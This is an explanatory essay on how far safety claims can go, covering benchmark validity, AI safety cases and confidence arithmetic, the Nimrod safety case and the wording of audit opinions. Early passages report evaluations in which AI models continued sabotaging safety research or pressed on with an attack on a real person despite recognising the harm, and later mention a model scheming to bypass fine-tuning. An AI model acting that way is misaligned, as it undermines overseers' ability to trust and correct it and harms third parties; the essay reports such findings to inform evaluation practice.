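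In November 2025 UK AISI found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging safety research, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that acted only when confident of success. By April 2026 it was also testing whether models would continue sabotage attempts, and found that Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. These were different models from the ones in November, so the results do not contradict each other. But anyone who had shortened the November finding to "Anthropic's models do not sabotage research" would have had to withdraw that claim within six months.

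### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score provides evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. The triage test has a serious weakness in this respect because all 600 patients were emergencies. A program that flagged every patient would also have scored 600 out of 600. The test measures whether the assistant catches emergencies, but not whether it can tell them apart from other cases, which is what "triage" means.

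Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the programmer it was about to attack was a real person with no connection to the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it went back to its task with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. An evaluator who tested the model's ethics with direct questions would have measured its ability to recognise harm but learned little about how it would act.

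For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

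Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions. Without random sampling, a bound such as 3/*n* applies to a hypothetical population of questions like those in the benchmark.

The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops at 2024. For most papers a single expert made the main judgements, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. But NIST has made a similar complaint about AI evaluations in general, many of which "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

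NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns automated tests of capability. In November, NIST also asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what people can do without it.

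### A ladder of sentences

The vendor could describe its result in sentences of very different strength. Each of the first six sentences in the table below requires its own evidence plus all the evidence required for the sentences above it. The vendor can write the second sentence now, but it can write the third only if it drew its cases at random from all the emergencies at the two hospitals.

| Sentence, from weakest to strongest | What it needs |
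|---|---|
| "We know of no emergency that the assistant has missed." | Honesty. The sentence is true even if nobody has looked. |
| "Version 1.0 missed none of the 600 emergencies in our test, which came from two hospitals and had notes in English." | An accurate record, a reliable grader and disclosure of any earlier attempts. |
| "At these two hospitals, version 1.0 misses at most 0.5% of emergencies (95% upper bound)." | Independent cases drawn at random from all emergencies there, including those that staff first overlooked. |
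| "At English-speaking hospitals in general, version 1.0 misses at most 0.5% of emergencies (95% upper bound)." | A random sample of many hospitals, and a bound that allows for similarity between cases from the same one. |
| "The miss rate will stay below 0.5% next year." | No untested changes to the program, and regular checks on patients it did not flag. |
| "The miss rate will stay below 0.5% even if someone tries to make the assistant fail." | Attacks by skilled people with realistic time and access, and a reason to think that others would do no better. |
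| "The assistant does not miss emergencies." | A proof that it cannot miss one, which no number of clean trials can provide. A program that flagged every patient would qualify. |

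## Confidence in assurance cases

The triage vendor's test covers only part of what keeps patients safe. A hospital must also know, for example, whether nurses will still read the notes that the assistant does not flag. An assurance case, of which the safety case is the best-known kind, brings such evidence together. Its author breaks one top claim into smaller claims and continues until each of the smallest rests directly on evidence.

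### From the top claim to the evidence

Many AI safety cases use a structure called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support.

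Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One of the claims beneath it is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument depends on noticing a new kind quickly and switching the system off. One branch of this hypothetical case looks like this:

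- **Claim:** Detecting a new type of attack and taking the system offline takes at most seven days.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** Staff take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.
    - **Evidence:** A successful test of the emergency procedure.
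    - **Side-claim:** The test was representative of real conditions.
  - **Side-claim:** The three stages follow one another without delay.

A side-claim states a condition that a step in the argument depends on. Without the last side-claim, all three sub-claims could be true and the shutdown could still take nine days because an email sat unread over a weekend.

Side-claims state much of the context and many of the assumptions that limit a case. The triage vendor would need one stating that a new hospital's notes resemble those from the two test hospitals. Some conditions, such as the underlying model staying the same, may be outside the vendor's control. Anyone who quotes the top claim without these conditions asserts more than the case supports.

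The example also shows how a claim can go further than its support. Another claim in the same branch is that a novel AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no past attack of a new type has done more. Together with a seven-day shutdown, this would support the conclusion that damage from a novel attack would be limited, but not that there is "no risk" of one. Barrett and colleagues do not present the fragment as a strong argument, and they note that it considers only financial harm.

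### A strong claim or a confident one

Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies for a developer whose evidence is imperfect. The developer can claim that the system "does not pose any cyber-risk" and accept lower confidence in the argument. Or it can make the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives is no more than a certain percentage, and hold that claim with more confidence. How strongly anyone should believe that the system is safe depends on both the claim and the confidence in it.

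Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical software, offer a way to combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, write the overall risk *R* as

*R* = *P*(ok) × *R*(ok) + (1 − *P*(ok)) × *R*(not ok)

Here *P*(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and *R*(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious incident at 0.1% and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 4%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. This is three times the developer's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

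The choice of claim does not change the system, so a reader with all these figures should be equally worried either way. But readers seldom have them all. When a developer makes the strong claim, all the doubt is in a separate statement about confidence, which the next person to quote the claim may drop. The weaker claim includes some of the doubt in its own wording. In related advice, Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers who want to state a probability of failure to make it part of the claim and build the case to justify it.

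### Assurance 2.0, step by step

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way of building assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They thought existing cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but were "floundering" when engineers applied them to systems driven by machine learning. Their method starts with logic and leaves any calculation until the end.

**Logical soundness** requires the smaller claims, together with their side-claims, to guarantee the claim above them. In the shutdown example they do, because without delays the total is 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days. Evidence cannot guarantee a claim in this way, so assessors must judge whether it is strong enough for them to treat the claim as true.

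A high probability does not show that the evidence supports a claim, because the claim may have been just as probable before anyone collected the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an invented example in which a program passes its tests, and the probability that it is correct is then 99.5%. The tests added little, because the starting assumptions already made that probability 98.5% and an incorrect program would have passed a third of the time.

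Next, people look for **defeaters**, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. In the shutdown example, a critic might find evidence that staff will not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The test still succeeded, but it no longer shows what would happen in an emergency.

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team that wrote the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They expect the developer to argue for its own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, so someone else needs to act as prosecutor. They cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers found that it might launch by accident. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

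They also had language models stand in for a panel of experts and estimate how likely eight defeaters were to hold up. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that a model schemes and bypasses fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar figures, which shows that the procedure is consistent but not that its estimates are accurate.

A developer may accept a residual doubt, meaning one it cannot remove, if it shows that the risk is negligible. It also has to consider how such doubts add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but 100 might not be. Barrett and colleagues found this step hard to apply to novel cyberattacks. If monitoring might miss some of them, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe.

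In probabilistic valuation, assessors estimate the probability of each claim that rests directly on evidence, then work upwards to the top claim. They do this only after the case has passed the other steps.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of working upwards, both of which Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed. The product method multiplies the confidence in the side-claim *W* by the confidence in each sub-claim *S*:

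*P*(claim) = *P*(*W*) × *P*(*S*₁) × … × *P*(*S*ₙ)

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one component is false cannot be greater than the sum of the chances that each is false, so

*P*(claim) ≥ 1 − [doubt(*W*) + doubt(*S*₁) + … + doubt(*S*ₙ)]

In the shutdown example, Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative figures that give a confidence of 48% in the monitoring, 81% in the updating and 56% in the shutdown. Without the side-claim about delays, the product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. The corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of zero.

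Barrett and colleagues then asked how good the components would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. There are seven components: the three sub-claims, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. If all have the same confidence *p*, the product method gives

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927

and the sum of doubts gives

7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, which leaves roughly one chance in 140 that it is false. That much confidence seems hard to justify for the claim that staff will promptly shut down a product that earns their employer money. A full safety case would also have many more components, and multiplying the confidence in 70 of them, at 99.3% each, would give only 61%.

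### When the arithmetic misleads

The product method assumes that the components are independent, so that one failing doesn't change the chance that the others fail. That is doubtful in the shutdown example, where the same team and budget may support all three stages. Suppose two necessary claims each have 90% confidence. Their product is 81%, which is too low if the claims always fail together, when the correct figure is 90%, and slightly too high if they never fail together, when it is 80%.

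The sum of doubts gives 80% in all these cases. It is a valid lower bound however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes independence.

Both methods also assume conjunction, meaning that the main claim holds only if every sub-claim is true. This can be much too pessimistic when the sub-claims are different checks on the same thing. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying these gives 85.5%, so the second check appears to lower confidence. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

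Here, assuming independence is optimistic, because two checks may share a blind spot. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the result by the engineers' confidence that the checks are independent and different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the overall figure falls to 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing alone gave 95% and would still provide some evidence if the second check added nothing.

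The table shows what happens to three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% under different assumptions, using figures from Bloomfield and Rushby.

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All three are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
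| Each stage builds on the last, which raises the second and third figures to 89% and 95% | Product of the raised figures | 76% |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the risks | Average | 85% |
| They largely repeat one another | Highest single figure | At least 90% |
| They are different checks on the same thing, with independent blind spots | Product of the doubts, subtracted from 1 | 99.7% |

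The same three estimates can therefore support a figure anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so readers learn very little if a developer publishes only the final percentage.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They do think the product is exactly right for the shutdown example, because the estimate for each stage already assumes that the previous stages worked. But the 22% is no more reliable than the three invented figures used to calculate it.

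None of these calculations accounts for anything missing from the case, such as an unlisted hazard. With the product and the sum of doubts, leaving out a doubtful claim even raises the confidence score, because every claim with any doubt attached lowers it. Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough cases will tend to get lower scores.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had seldom run experiments or checked them against past cases. They usually presented one example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and got implausible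 answers.

Graydon and Holloway altered an example in which a system's safety depends on having eliminated two hazards and on the list of hazards being complete. When they cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the method lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another type of example, one very weak sub-claim has little effect on the result when combined with 19 strong ones. They also showed that an average depends on how an author divides up the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%, but if the author splits the first into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

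Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these problems arise because the other methods use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 would reject a case with a nearly worthless hazard list before anyone calculated confidence in it. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply by the confidence in the list, and the result would be 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign.

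The reply about the hazard list is convincing, but the one about weak sub-claims depends on how much confidence assessors require before they accept a sub-claim as true. If they accept one at 70% and average it with 19 others at 99%, the result is 97.6%, which almost completely hides the weak sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also defend their method mainly with worked examples, so they have not answered the objection that nobody has tested these methods against real outcomes.

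*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence. The interviews also raised the problem of "confidence in confidence", which is whether an analyst should trust the confidence figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case. They recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. They want assessors to use numerical confidence estimates to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more work is worthwhile. A company that announced "95% confidence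 in our safety case" in a press release would be using such an estimate in a way Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend.

### Types of claim and records of doubt

Lee and colleagues worry that developers use the same words for different things, so one team's "robustness claim" may not mean what another team expects. They sort claims into three overlapping types: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. For the triage assistant, an assertion might be that it is acceptably safe, a constraint that it never removes a patient from the queue without a nurse's approval, and a capability claim that it cannot interpret handwritten notes. Each needs different evidence. Engineers can enforce the approval rule in software, while the handwriting claim requires a serious attempt to make the assistant read handwritten notes.

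Lee and colleagues also distinguish five types of argument, including comparative ones. Developers often compare an AI system with the people or older system it would replace, which may never have been formally certified. They can then show at most that the new system is no worse. If a hospital's staff currently miss 3% of emergencies, an AI assistant that is "no worse than current practice" could also miss 3%. A vendor who called the assistant "safe" on this basis would be overclaiming.

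Defeaters need clear wording as much as claims do. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. They propose a standard card with six headings: what, when, who, why, where and how. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The card would record who raised the defeater and what expertise they had, which version of the drone it concerned, how serious it was, what the engineers did about it and what risk remained. It would also keep the arguments that reviewers rejected, so that a later auditor could judge whether the rejections were right.

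A card for the triage assistant might read "unless the hospital uses abbreviations that did not appear in the test notes", and list an event that should reopen the question, such as a sale to a new hospital. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies and have not yet studied whether they help users. It is also unclear how much a set of resolved cards should reassure anyone. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence in a case or only restore it to its level before someone raised the doubt.

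### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Independent reported that a military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, then led an independent investigation of the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

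The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000 and concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave (2017) described the failings of the Nimrod safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. About 40% of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the risk that fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression system. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part in preparing it,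 and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

Calling the Nimrod "safe" was therefore an overclaim even before the fire, and a careful reviewer could have caught it in 2005 by comparing the conclusion with the state of the hazards. Under Assurance 2.0, a single serious unresolved hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. But no method helps if its users have already made up their minds. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft was ageing and the air force had begun to fly it much more heavily.

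Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and for arguing that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints, including that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave also distrusted diagrams, some of which were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. This is a problem for Barrett and colleagues, who recommend visual displays for explaining confidence to executives. A colour-coded chart may help an executive find the weak points in an argument, but it may also make a poor argument look thorough.

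Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", having the armed forces or their regulator write them instead of contractors, and giving front-line crews and engineers a major role. Each aircraft type would have one concise case that staff kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised to the families and promised to consider the recommendations as a high priority, as WiredGov recorded. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying.

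Haddon-Cave also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should indicate where work remains. This wording might have prompted an official at that PowerPoint session to ask which risks were controlled, and whether they included a fuel leak next to a hot pipe. The Nimrod's case would still have been false, because its risks were not controlled.

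## Audit opinions and levels of assurance

The Nimrod's safety case could describe the aircraft in any words, but financial auditors have much less freedom in how they word their conclusions. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm examines them and reports its conclusion in sentences that come mostly from a rulebook. In many countries, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes that rulebook. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

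### What a clean opinion asserts

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives a clean opinion. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 700 (Revised)*, it can begin, "In our opinion, the accompanying financial statements present fairly, in all material respects". The rest of the sentence names what the statements show and the accounting rules the managers had to follow. Auditors in some countries write that the accounts "give a true and fair view", which the IAASB treats as equivalent.

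An auditor gives an opinion on the accounts rather than the company, so a badly run company that reports its losses accurately should get a clean opinion. The opinion covers only the stated dates. The auditor must explain that reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. An audit is more likely to miss fraud than an honest mistake, because people who commit fraud may forge documents or work together to hide it.

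An audit opinion would mean little without the accounting rules that serve as its criteria. When accountants give assurance on subjects that have no accounting rules, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of an IAASB standard, requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. One of its examples is customer satisfaction, which a company could measure by the complaints it resolved or by repeat purchases. These measures could give opposite results, so "customer satisfaction is high" means little until the accountant names the measure.

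If suitable criteria do not exist, the accountant must normally decline the work or report on a narrower aspect that has them. Offering a lower level of assurance does not remove the need for suitable criteria. A vendor who wants an accountant's opinion that its AI system is "safe" would therefore first have to say what counts as safe.

### "In all material respects"

An error is material if, alone or combined with other errors, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Without the phrase "in all material respects", an auditor would be vouching for every figure, and that would take more checking than anyone could afford.

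If a company makes a profit of £20 million before tax, auditors often start with a materiality threshold of about 5% of that profit, or £1 million. A £30,000 mistake in the travel budget would be far too small to matter, but the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) tells auditors that materiality does not depend on size alone. A mistake of the same size might be material if it turned a loss into a profit or concealed a payment to a director.

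Readers of an audit opinion often do not know what materiality threshold the auditor used. Auditors of listed companies in Britain publish the threshold, but American auditors generally do not.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and findings

A clean audit opinion provides reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Auditors cannot be certain because they test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, an accountant does less work, and may examine fewer items and rely mainly on questioning staff and checking whether the figures follow plausible trends.

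Accounting textbooks describe the difference with a simple model. The risk that an auditor gives a clean report on accounts with a material error is

inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%. If the auditor's tests would miss 20% of such errors, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. With lighter tests that would miss 60%, it rises to 12%. Real reports contain no such percentages, because under the international rules this risk is a matter of judgement.

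Readers have to infer the level of assurance from the wording of the opinion. Suppose a software vendor promises to delete customers' files within 30 days of a request and hires an accountant to check.

| Type of work | Who chooses the tests | What the accountant might write |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The accountant | "In our opinion, the vendor met its 30-day deletion promise in all material respects." |
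| Limited assurance | The accountant | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the vendor materially broke its 30-day deletion promise." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The accountant and the client together | "We compared 40 deletion dates with the dates of the requests. The vendor deleted 38 files within 30 days and two after 41 days." |

The limited assurance sentence, like "we found no evidence that the assistant misses emergencies", could be true even if the accountant had hardly looked. To guard against this, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard requires the accountant to direct tests at the areas where material errors are likely and to follow up anything suspicious until it is resolved. The report must also summarise the work and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

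Limited assurance covers a wide range. At a minimum, it must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, and at the top of the range it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Two accountants could do very different amounts of work and write the same conclusion. Readers can see the difference only in the summary of the work, which a vendor quoting the conclusion is likely to leave out.

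An accountant who performs agreed-upon procedures gives no conclusion. In a sample report from the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), an accountant gets a list of 125 contracts and identifies 37 worth more than $25,000. All 37 went out to at least three approved bidders, and the final payments were within $100 of the agreed prices. The accountant does not conclude that the organisation buys things properly, and must warn that further procedures might have turned up other matters. According to the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, the accountant cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion without having assessed which errors would be material and how likely those errors are.

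For these reports, the IAASB accepts words for specific actions, such as "compare", "recalculate" and "observe", but warns against "certify" and "verify", which imply a conclusion. Even "test" may be too vague unless the accountant explains what the test involved. The aim is that another accountant who repeated the procedures would get equivalent results.

The main danger of these reports is that the client helps to choose the procedures. A vendor could ask for checks it knows it will pass, and every sentence in the report would still be true. The IAASB tells accountants to refuse work if they know the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, such as procedures chosen to bias readers.

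### When the auditor cannot give a clean opinion

An auditor may find that the accounts are wrong, or may be unable to get enough evidence to tell. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* combines this distinction with a judgement about whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure fundamental to understanding them.

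| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor found a misstatement** | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the effects of" the problem | Adverse opinion: the accounts "do not present fairly" |
| **The auditor could not get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects of" the problem | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor does "not express an opinion" |

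The published examples show how this works:

- **Qualified opinion:** A company values its unsold stock at what it paid, although some of it would now sell for less. The auditor says by how much this overstates the stock and accepts the rest of the accounts.
- **Adverse opinion:** A group leaves a newly acquired company out of its combined accounts. This distorts so many figures that the auditor rejects the accounts as a whole.
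- **Disclaimer of opinion:** A company has not counted its stock for two years and no longer has evidence of what its older property and equipment cost. The auditor cannot tell whether the accounts are right or wrong.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion gives no assurance at all. This is a much stronger statement than a disclaimer in a software manual, where a vendor who writes "results may contain errors" still wants customers to rely on the product. The PCAOB also prohibits auditors from using a disclaimer to avoid bad news, so auditors who know that the accounts materially break accounting rules must say so.

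Both boards require a qualified opinion to state an exception, usually with the words "except for". They forbid "subject to", which they consider neither clear nor forceful enough. The PCAOB also rejects "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because it draws attention to the auditor's difficulty rather than to what may be wrong with the accounts.

Other rules prevent good news from obscuring bad news. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve individual items in them. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor should not even list the procedures they completed, since that might overshadow the disclaimer. AI companies have no equivalent rule, so a system card can put one sentence about an untested risk after 20 pages of successful tests.

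Managers sometimes cause the lack of evidence themselves, for example by preventing the auditor from watching a stock count. The auditor must then ask them to remove the restriction, raise the matter with the board if they refuse, and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign if practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

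### Doubts that leave the opinion unchanged

An auditor can use an emphasis paragraph to draw attention to something important to readers that the accounts already report properly, such as a fire that destroyed the company's main factory. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 706 (Revised)* requires the auditor to add that the opinion is not modified. It also warns that widespread use of such paragraphs may weaken their effect. In the United States, auditors of public companies have not used them widely, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2020).

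A going-concern warning is more serious. Managers normally prepare accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business. If there is significant doubt about this and the managers disclose it adequately, the auditor reports a "material uncertainty" in a separate section. The opinion stays unmodified, according to IAASB (2025) staff guidance. A company can therefore receive an unmodified opinion and go bankrupt a few months later without the auditor having made a mistake. If the managers conceal the doubt, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion.

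The PCAOB's *AS 3101* also requires many auditors to report critical audit matters. These are matters that the auditor discussed with the company's audit committee, that relate to material parts of the accounts, and that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. For a software company, a critical audit matter might be whether it recorded the income from a five-year contract in the right years. The auditor explains why the matter was difficult and how they dealt with it, but must not hedge the opinion or give a separate opinion on that matter.

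Critical audit matters show where the auditor had to use the most judgement, but not how close the auditor came to a different conclusion. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* reports that the average number of critical audit matters per audit report keeps falling at firms of all sizes, and that the board is investigating why. Audits may have become more straightforward, or auditors may have learned to disclose less.

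### SOC 2 reports

Software vendors often show customers a SOC 2 report, which accountants prepare under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It concerns the vendor's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect its systems and customers' data. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time).

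In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the vendor had suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose the triage vendor has a rule to cancel departing employees' access to patient notes within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the rule and check that the software can enforce it. For a Type 2 report, they might also pick 25 of the 60 employees who left between January and June and check when each lost access.

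A Type 2 report is stronger evidence, but neither type shows that the assistant catches emergencies. Even an opinion on "processing integrity" does not establish a clinical miss rate, because the accountant judges the vendor's controls against the vendor's own commitments and requirements. Neither type guarantees that the controls will work next month or that nobody will break in.

Vendors often exclude from the report the controls of the cloud company that runs their servers, and assume that customers will do certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of their own former staff. A Type 2 report also lists the tests that controls failed, and the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the failures were not serious enough to modify it. A hospital that sees only a "SOC 2" badge on a website learns none of this. The IAASB's assurance rules require accountants who report with a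 symbol to make the written report readily available too.

### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors deliver. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and non-auditors in New Zealand about the duties auditors have and should have. She attributed 50% of the gap to reasonable duties that the law and professional standards did not impose, 34% to unreasonable expectations, and 16% to a belief that auditors performed their existing duties badly. Clearer wording could help mainly with the unreasonable expectations, which were only about a third of the gap.

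Porter asked about auditors' duties in general, so the survey does not show what people infer from a particular report. The standard-setters expect some misunderstandings. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the assurance standard, an accountant whose report wording is set by law must consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion. If extra explanation could not prevent the misunderstanding, the accountant must normally decline the work. Accountants should also avoid writing that they worked "by reference to" the standard, because this imprecise wording may mislead readers about whether the work complied with it.

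Readers of assurance reports may skip explanations of the terms. In an experiment on climate terms, readers seldom opened a separate table of definitions. A customer who sees only "nothing has come to our attention" could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance, the higher level.

### Is standard wording worth having?

The IAASB argues that consistent wording makes it easier to identify audits that followed recognised international standards, which adds to their credibility. Consistent wording also helps readers spot unusual cases. A bank that reads hundreds of audit reports will notice "except for" because nearly all reports lack it. Fixed wording also rules out "subject to", which helps auditors resist if the clients who pay them press for softer language.

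A clean opinion contains very little information, because the same wording covers a company whose accounts were easy to confirm and one whose auditor nearly refused to sign. According to A&O Shearman's *PCAOB Adopts New Auditor Reporting Standard*, American audit reports had stayed substantially the same since the 1940s when the PCAOB revised them in 2017. The PCAOB added critical audit matters but kept the traditional pass/fail opinion, as the National Law Review noted. Standard wording also can't show whether the auditor did the work, as clients of BF Borgers discovered when US regulators permanently suspended the firm in 2024.

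Stating the conclusion in standard wording and describing the difficult parts in the auditor's own words seems better than doing either alone. But the standard wording works only because accountants share detailed criteria and rules about how much evidence they need. AI auditors have not yet agreed on an equivalent, although Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels. Anyone who wrote that a model was "safe in all material respects" would borrow the authority of a financial audit without saying what "safe" meant or which failures were material. Where those definitions are missing, a plain list of procedures and findings is better calibrated, even though it leaves the buyer to decide whether the auditor ran the right tests.

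## Claims on medical device labels

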